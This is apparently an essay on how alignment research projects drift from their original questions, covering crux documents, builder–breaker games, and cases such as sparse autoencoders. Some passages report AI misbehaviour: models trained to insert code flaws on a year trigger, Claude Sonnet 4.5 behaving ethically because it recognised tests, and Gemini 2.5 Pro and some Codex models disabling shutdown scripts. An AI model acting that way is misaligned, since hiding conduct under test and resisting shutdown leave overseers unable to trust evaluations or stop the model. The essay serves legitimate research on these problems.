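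Other researchers turn their worries into quantities. To judge how well people could supervise a capable AI, they might ask how long an expert would need to find a danger that someone else had spent ten hours hiding in a piece of work. A group could measure this with human volunteers. Some quantities can be measured in principle but not in practice, such as the size of the smallest network that could plan and carry out a wide range of difficult tasks. Measuring it directly would require running every possible program in order of length until one succeeded, which would be impossible and dangerous. Researchers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as trends in smaller models and comparisons with the human brain.

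A quantity can also be interesting without being a crux. If a team would do the same work whether the chance of some danger was 20% or 80%, a better estimate within that range won't change its plans.

It is much less clear how often groups keep crux documents for their own projects. The published examples mostly concern large questions about the field, and they don't show that teams return to these documents when evidence arrives. One reader of the overview *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* commented that nobody else had commented, and asked where people would "even sit down and hash this out". MATS gives points for stated assumptions and key uncertainties, which is a step towards a crux document but doesn't show that crux documents are standard practice.

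### A crux document for the invented team

Suppose the invented project starts on 1 March and lasts four months. In the first week, the team writes down three beliefs:

| Belief | Observation that would refute it | Check by |
|---|---|---|
| A probe that recognises falsehood also recognises deception. | It flags fewer than 5 of 10 conversations in which a model misleads a customer with true statements, or at least 5 of 10 honest ones. | 31 March |
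| The probe recognises falsehood on topics outside its training data. | Its accuracy on new topics is below 80%. | 30 April |
| The probe responds to falsehood, not to how common a statement is. | It rates popular misconceptions as truer than obscure facts. | 31 May |

The line about deception would expose the swap, because a perfect detector of false statements would pass the checks on new topics and popular misconceptions but miss the customer conversations. The team should therefore check that line first, using a rough early version of the probe, before spending three more months improving its accuracy.

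If the team has no deceptive conversations, its members could write some or instruct a model to mislead the customer. They need very few to discover a serious failure. If the conversations are independent, a probe that catches 80% of deceptive ones has less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than five out of ten, and a probe that catches only 10% has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more. Failing would show that the belief is false in a simple case, but passing would not show that the probe can catch a model that deceives people without instructions.

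The date is useful even if nobody runs the test. If someone opens the document on 31 March and the conversations do not exist, they will see that the team has spent a month on something else and learned nothing about deception. Noticing this takes no special insight, but someone has to check the document that day. The team could also decide in advance to rename the project as a study of falsehood if the probe fails or the conversations are still missing a fortnight later.

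This protection disappears if the line about deception is missing. A team can list only the cruxes it sees, so one that had already drifted might instead list beliefs about new topics, longer statements and larger models. Each belief could have a precise refuting observation and a date, and the document would look rigorous while leaving out the belief that mattered. A longer list would not necessarily help, since Sabien warns that people who want to win an argument may bury their real crux among many supporting points.

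The team could reduce the risk by taking at least one belief from every step in its theory of change, including the step it left out between training a probe and detecting deception.

### One round of building and breaking

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. Christiano had already been working in much the same way, alternating between proposing a method for aligning AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail.

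Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while a tampered camera still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the AI must contain some information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They want to train an extra part of the network, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

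A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, in which people are confident about what happened, and hopes that it will also answer correctly in hard ones.
2. The breaker describes a test case. Both the model and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but they use different variables. The model might record what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
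3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This "direct translator" converts the model's variables into the ones people use, and answers from those.
4. The breaker describes a reporter that training could produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

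The breaker wins this round. People judge the easy cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score in training. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The breaker only has to show that training could produce the human simulator, and nothing in the proposal rules that out.

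In a later round, the builder suggests having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera and the observer thinks of only three others, a reporter that copies the observer will get the answer wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter would do perfectly in training but could still miss tampering that no human would understand.

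Christiano and colleagues limit the breaker to cases where the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly, but gives a clearly wrong answer. The breaker may use a thief who quickly replaces the diamond with a fake, but not someone who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues openly state that this restriction narrows the problem, so it is a declared change of question.

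### What a breaker can expose

The invented team could run the same exercise in a few minutes. As builder, it proposes training a probe on true and false statements, and says the probe should respond to deception. As breaker, it describes another probe that responds only to falsehood. Both probes could score 96% on the held-out statements, much as Jayabahu's two probes both scored perfectly on ally conversations. The team would have little reason to dismiss the second probe as implausible, since the training labels mark only whether each statement is true or false.

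The breaker has a narrower task than a devil's advocate, who may attack a project on any grounds. The breaker must describe something that would pass the team's test and still be useless. The team can check whether the description fits the data without knowing whether the breaker believes it. The breaker's sincerity may therefore matter less than sincerity did in the devil's-advocate experiments, although those experiments did not test this kind of task.

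However, a breaker tests whether a proposal solves the stated problem. If the team says it wants a probe for false statements, a probe that responds to falsehood is no longer a counterexample. A conscientious breaker would look for awkward cases such as double negatives and very long sentences, and fixing them would improve the team's answer to the easier question.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem for a while before choosing one part of it, because a solution to one part may not fit into any overall plan. The invented team could first ask how a company would discover that its model was deceiving people, and only later how to train a probe. The essay also treats a fiddly technical objection as a good sign, since a breaker who thought the whole plan was doomed should have said so. That inference would be dangerous in a drifted project,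 where the breaker may have only technical objections because they have accepted the wrong question.

The builder–breaker game could even cause drift. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if it fails in any plausible case, however unlikely, because they want methods that will still work when AI becomes much more capable. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objects that researchers who keep assuming speculative dangers will end up exploring a tiny, contorted set of solutions and become "totally out-of-touch from the reality of the problem". The commenter would rather find out by experiment when a failure occurs. The essay's author replies that the builder can make that argument within the game, and that people can play it with probabilities.

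The reply is fair, but it only works if the builder actually makes the argument. A team that spends six months designing around one ingenious counterexample may end up solving the counterexample instead of its target problem. Before changing its project, the team should ask how likely the case is and whether a small experiment could settle it. The invented team's counterexample is clearly plausible enough to take seriously, because salespeople already mislead customers with true statements.

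Outsiders can also take part in builder–breaker exercises if a group describes its problem in detail. The Alignment Research Center ran a competition with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions to its problem. At one stage it had assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to several approaches that its report had not discussed. However, every entrant had to accept the center's description of the problem.

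### Breakers at MATS and Anthropic

*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a participant's account of Wentworth's workshops in late 2022. In groups of two or three, one person listed as many alignment proposals as they could in a shared document. The others wrote objections underneath, and the first person tried to repair the proposals. Four weeks later, after reading about known obstacles, participants repeated the exercise and looked for recurring failures, which Wentworth considers the core problems. The participant found that a quick session required people to already know the proposals and their weaknesses.

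Another of these workshops was closer to looking for drift. Participants read paper abstracts and explained how each experiment might fail to measure what its authors thought it measured. The aim was to practise recognising misleading experiments, not to criticise the papers. Someone who had practised on strangers' abstracts might find it easier to ask the same question about a deception probe. The account covers one mentor's group, so it doesn't show that MATS as a whole uses either exercise.

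In *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, participants write their best proposal for avoiding a catastrophe, then examine it until they understand how it fails. The author's impression, from running an earlier version as a workshop, is that several rounds bring out assumptions that would otherwise stay "implicit or unnoticed". A drifting team needs to find such assumptions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given a permanent team a similar job. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, describes the team he leads as a "second line of defense". Under the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, as of October 2024, other staff wrote reports on what a model could do and what safeguards it needed. Hubinger's team looked for weaknesses in both kinds of report and gave its views to the chief executive and another senior officer, who made the final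 decisions. When the team began, its job was to question whether Anthropic's evaluations and commitments would be enough for the risks they addressed, not to run the evaluations. Checking the evaluation code would not answer that question, because it is about relevance.

Anthropic has published some of this work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two reviews accompanied the report, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger and an independent one by METR. Internal reviewers can learn more about how their colleagues work, but they are assessing their own employer. Because both reviews are public, readers can check whether METR raised anything the internal reviewers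 did not.

Hubinger's team also deliberately trains models to misbehave in order to study them, as biologists study disease in mice. He suggests using these "model organisms" as test cases for arguments that an AI system is safe. In one project, the team trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year, and further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a model could give the invented team some of the deceptive examples it lacks, though deception that researchers train into a model may differ from deception that arises by itself.

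### Breaking the list of cruxes

A breaker could also examine a crux document. The leader would hand over the document, together with the original question, and ask:

> "Suppose every belief on this list is true. How could a model still deceive its user without setting off the probe?"

If the team had listed only beliefs about new topics, longer statements and larger models, the breaker could answer that the model might say nothing false, which would show that the list was missing a crux. If the team had also included the line about deception, the breaker would have to look further, perhaps to a model that misleads people over several conversations. The team could add an example of this to its test without changing the project's direction.

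A determined breaker will nearly always find some further case, so the team still has to judge which ones deserve a test.

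## Has any of these practices been shown to catch drift?

None of the experiments described so far shows that these practices catch research drift, because none counted how often researchers noticed that they had swapped their question. Ebadian and colleagues came closest, since some of the flaws they planted made an experiment measure the wrong thing, but they tested language models, not researchers. Lakens and Tiokhin's paid critics found limits in what an experiment tested, but they examined only one manuscript.

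Two other kinds of evidence are indirectly relevant. Some researchers compare a study's dated plan with the finished paper, which can reveal changes the authors never noticed. In alignment research, people have published accounts of projects, or whole areas of work, that they think pursued the wrong question.

### Comparing the plan with the paper

Clinical trials suit this kind of comparison because many countries require researchers to register a trial before it starts and list its outcomes. An outcome is something the trial measures, such as whether patients survive, and the primary outcome is the main one. Researchers who choose their outcomes after seeing the data may report a chance result as a real effect.

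*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each paper with the most recent list of planned outcomes dated before the trial began. It applied the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which let researchers change outcomes if they declare and explain the change in the paper. Outcomes changed in this way counted as correctly reported, much as a declared change of question does not count as drift.

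| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes | 97, of which 76% appeared as primary outcomes |
| Planned secondary outcomes | 818, of which 55% appeared |
| Trials missing at least one primary outcome | 13 of 67 |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365, or about five per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 |

When researchers added an outcome, they declared it as new only 14% of the time. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

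These figures don't measure the rate of drift. A trial that drops one of a dozen secondary outcomes may still answer its original question. The record also doesn't show why the outcomes changed. Some researchers may have forgotten their original list, while others may have acted in bad faith by picking the results that looked best. One team had planned to report how long patients stayed in hospital, but split this into survivors' length of stay and days to death so that a difference in deaths would not distort the comparison. That sounds like a good reason, but the paper didn't mention it.

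The method's great advantage is that it does not depend on the researchers' insight, because somebody comparing two lists can spot a missing outcome without having to doubt the team's reasoning. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, and Goldacre and colleagues know of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. They applied the same standard to their own study, declaring two outcomes that they had added at the end.

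Getting journals to act was much harder. Goldacre and colleagues sent them 58 correction letters, of which 23 were published. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* said that interested readers could make the comparison for themselves. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* posted the letters online and formally corrected one trial. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", although the guidelines only ask researchers to disclose their changes.

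In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed how the trials' authors responded to the 23 published letters. Twenty teams replied, and nearly all the replies contained statements that Goldacre and colleagues considered inaccurate or problematic. Some authors argued that they had fixed their outcomes before unblinding the data, but the guidelines cover any change since the trial began. Others pointed out that trials are hard work, or said that they had not meant to manipulate the findings. Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their verdict isn't neutral, but they put the letters and coding sheets online for others to check.

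Judged by the three-part test for a remedy, the project raised the objection every time but seldom got a change. It also sent its letters after publication, when it was too late to redesign the trials. Making the same comparison halfway through a research project would leave time to run a missing test.

Psychologists have compared papers with their preregistrations, which are dated plans that researchers file before a study. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool for structuring these comparisons. It cites a work that, according to that work's title, offers data indicating that editors and reviewers do not check preregistrations during review.

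### Changes that leave no trace

Even a careful comparison would miss some swaps. Suppose the invented team had registered this plan:

> "We will build a deception probe. Our primary outcome is its accuracy on held-out statements."

The finished paper reports that outcome, 96%, so the team would get full marks even though it swapped its question when it chose the measure, before registering anything. If the team had instead registered a plan to report the share of deceptive conversations that the probe flags, a checker would immediately see that the figure was missing.

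A project also needs one authoritative version of its plan. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. A research plan written for a training programme could supply a dated record, but not if the team's grant application and project notes each describe the project differently.

Sometimes a measure starts to measure something different even though neither it nor the plan has changed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. In a pre-release audit, an Anthropic team altered the model's activations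 to suppress this awareness, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The tests were supposed to show how the model behaves, but had come to show how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Comparing Anthropic's test plan with its results would not have revealed this change, because it was in the model. The 8% is also open to question. Google DeepMind notes that the alteration itself could have introduced some misaligned behaviour, though it doubts that this happened.

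### Three cases from alignment research

Published cases of possible drift are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice the problem and be willing to write about it. Suppose 100 projects drift, people catch 20 of them, and five of those 20 get a public account. A reader would see five cases, all of them caught, and none of the 80 that nobody noticed. Successful prevention would also be missing, because a premortem that kept a project on course in its first week would leave no drift to describe. Published cases can show how people have noticed drift, but not how common it is or which practice catches the most.

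One case concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for breaking a model's activations into components that people can understand. Another is Wentworth's claim in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of the field works on easier problems than the ones that matter. In a third, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language.

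| | Sparse autoencoders | Alignment as a field | AI scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original question** | Can the tool make any activation interpretable? | How can people align AI that is far more capable than they are? | Do AI systems covertly pursue misaligned goals? |
| **Question answered** | How accurately can it rebuild activations from a few components? | Various easier ones, in Wentworth's view | Can a system's behaviour look like scheming? (inferred from the criticism) |
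| **Who noticed** | The team itself | A researcher who prefers other approaches | Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute |
| **By what means** | A practical test against a simpler method | Personal judgement | A historical comparison |
| **How late** | After much of a year's work | After several years | While the research was still under way |
| **Do the researchers accept it?** | They admit tactical errors but do not call them drift | Many dispute it | The criticism is of a field, so no one team can answer for it |

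### A team that tested its own tool

An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few components, called latents, from a very large set. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one concept. They train the SAE to rebuild the activations as accurately as possible from as few latents as possible, so every training run produces two convenient measures of progress.

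Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they might make any activation interpretable. In an early progress update, the team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of latents. But perfect accuracy seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or how reducing it related to the usefulness of SAEs. The team later felt it had learned little about its original question in the six months after an influential paper on the method.

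A prediction that could fail helped the team notice the drift. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible on a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. Comparing the plan with the results would not have revealed the drift, because the stated goals were about the tool and the team did work on the tool.

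Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reporting for the team in 2025, chose to study the detection of harmful requests. Some requests included a jailbreak, wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. They trained probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others and on prompts from different collections. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to perform better on new material because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

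An ordinary linear probe, which can use all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE latent could not fit its training data. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of SAE research.

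The team pointed out two limits of the test. With help from SAEs, it had found accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts and removed them before the comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have learned those differences, so removing them slightly favoured the probe. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case an SAE could work correctly and still fail the task.

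The team said that its own results would not have justified the change on their own, but other groups had reached similar conclusions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. This evidence isn't fully independent, because two of the researchers also worked on the Google DeepMind report. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues admit that promising results repeatedly misled them at first. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, but the advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

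By December 2025, Google DeepMind was describing its choice of measures as one of several "significant tactical errors". This is the clearest admission of problem substitution in the three cases. Researchers acting in good faith had improved a number that was a poor measure of what they wanted to know. It is less clear that the substitution went unnoticed, since the team's published goals had openly been about SAEs. The team also gave up its older ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, but it announced and explained that decision, so this was a declared change of question.

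The deciding test resembles a crux, because the team said in advance what it should see if its belief was right. A similar test would probably have helped the invented team, which could have asked what a company could do with its probe that it couldn't do before. But the SAE team had no comparison group, and the other groups' results also influenced its decision, so we can't tell from this case how much the test contributed.

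### What the team does now

Google DeepMind's team now bases its projects on a "North Star", a meaningful stepping-stone towards making advanced AI go well, and on a proxy task that it can try on today's models. Before adopting a proxy task, researchers ask whether success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. The invented team would have had to answer no. Google DeepMind's team warns that a lie detector catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

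For open-ended exploration, the Google DeepMind team sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task that could confirm what it has found. It recommends including someone from outside the project in this review. Researchers may continue exploring, but they should decide to do so consciously "rather than drifting". These rules are sensible, but the team doesn't compare projects that followed them with projects that didn't.

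Some readers think the new approach could itself cause drift. In the comments, Richard suggests that a project to stop models from behaving differently when tested could gradually turn into one that produces evidence to persuade politicians and heads of AI companies. He also doubts that researchers can plan important discoveries by working back from their effects, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying it. Another commenter, Rohin, replies that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects to mixing aims and wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

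Richard and Rohin disagree about which problem the field should prioritize, not about drift, and no proxy task can settle that disagreement.

### Judging a whole field

Wentworth makes a much larger claim with weaker support. He mostly assumes that alignment researchers concentrate on easy problems, because he says answering every researcher's defence would fill hundreds of pages, and he links to other essays for the detailed arguments. He doesn't compare any project's original question with its results, which Goldacre and colleagues did for trials.

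He also expects researchers to disagree, and writes that somebody who flinches from a hard problem will always find a rationalisation. If researchers would deny streetlighting whether or not they were doing it, their denials are poor evidence for or against his claim. To find out who is right, someone would have to examine what a project's results imply about its target problem.

A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that work can look like an evasion and still lead to the solution. The commenter recalls language and vision specialists who insisted that neural networks only matched patterns and made no progress towards real understanding. That view became harder to defend as the networks improved. Many academics also disliked GPT-2, which in retrospect was an important step. Wentworth accepts part of this, but thinks people can often see when work isn't leading anywhere. He suggests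 asking whether a result would still matter if researchers solved the rest of the problem and several other things changed unpredictably.

The two partly agreed about interpretability. Wentworth thought that most of the work there was poor, usually because of streetlighting, but that the pressures on researchers "don't seem too bad". He said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the field seemed to have. The following year, Google DeepMind's team speculated that interpretability researchers had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. Wentworth had been looking for this kind of mistake, but he was relatively lenient towards the area that soon produced the clearest admission of it.

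Other commenters questioned whether Wentworth could identify the right problem. One considered him far too confident that his imagined newcomer was right to give up on eliciting latent knowledge, and thought people often abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Another pointed out that theoretical research on the "hard" problems has few reliable signs of progress, so it can end in elegant mathematics with no practical use. A later reviewer said Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS participants. Another reviewer found his account of streetlighting insightful, but did not think alignment research must always aim directly at a big problem.

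Wentworth's own remedy is to recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, rather than to adopt a review practice. He believes they will see how to approach the hard problems and so have less reason to avoid them. If he is right, asking a team to consider whether its work is relevant won't be enough when nobody on the team can see an alternative.

### Scheming and signing apes

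Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Summerfield and colleagues think research on it could repeat three mistakes from the ape studies: attributing human traits too readily to another kind of agent, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and failing to set out a strong theoretical framework. They recommend ways to avoid these mistakes. Their criticism is about methods and doesn't establish that current AI systems cannot scheme.

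The link to drift is an inference. A team might set out to discover whether a model schemes and end up collecting striking transcripts in which it appears to scheme. Each transcript could be genuine, and the collection would grow every month, much like the invented team's accuracy. Without a theory of what would count as scheming and what would count against it, the team might never notice that its question had changed from whether the model schemes to whether it appears to.

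A historical comparison can help by giving people a known pattern to look for, even in work they admire. But finding out whether a particular study fits the pattern requires a test in which scheming and the innocent explanation predict different results.

Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it could not both complete the task and allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

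The researchers wanted to know whether the model's resistance to shutdown was really misaligned, but the disabled script showed only that a model can resist. They found the simpler explanation by reading what the model had written and changing its instructions. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions.
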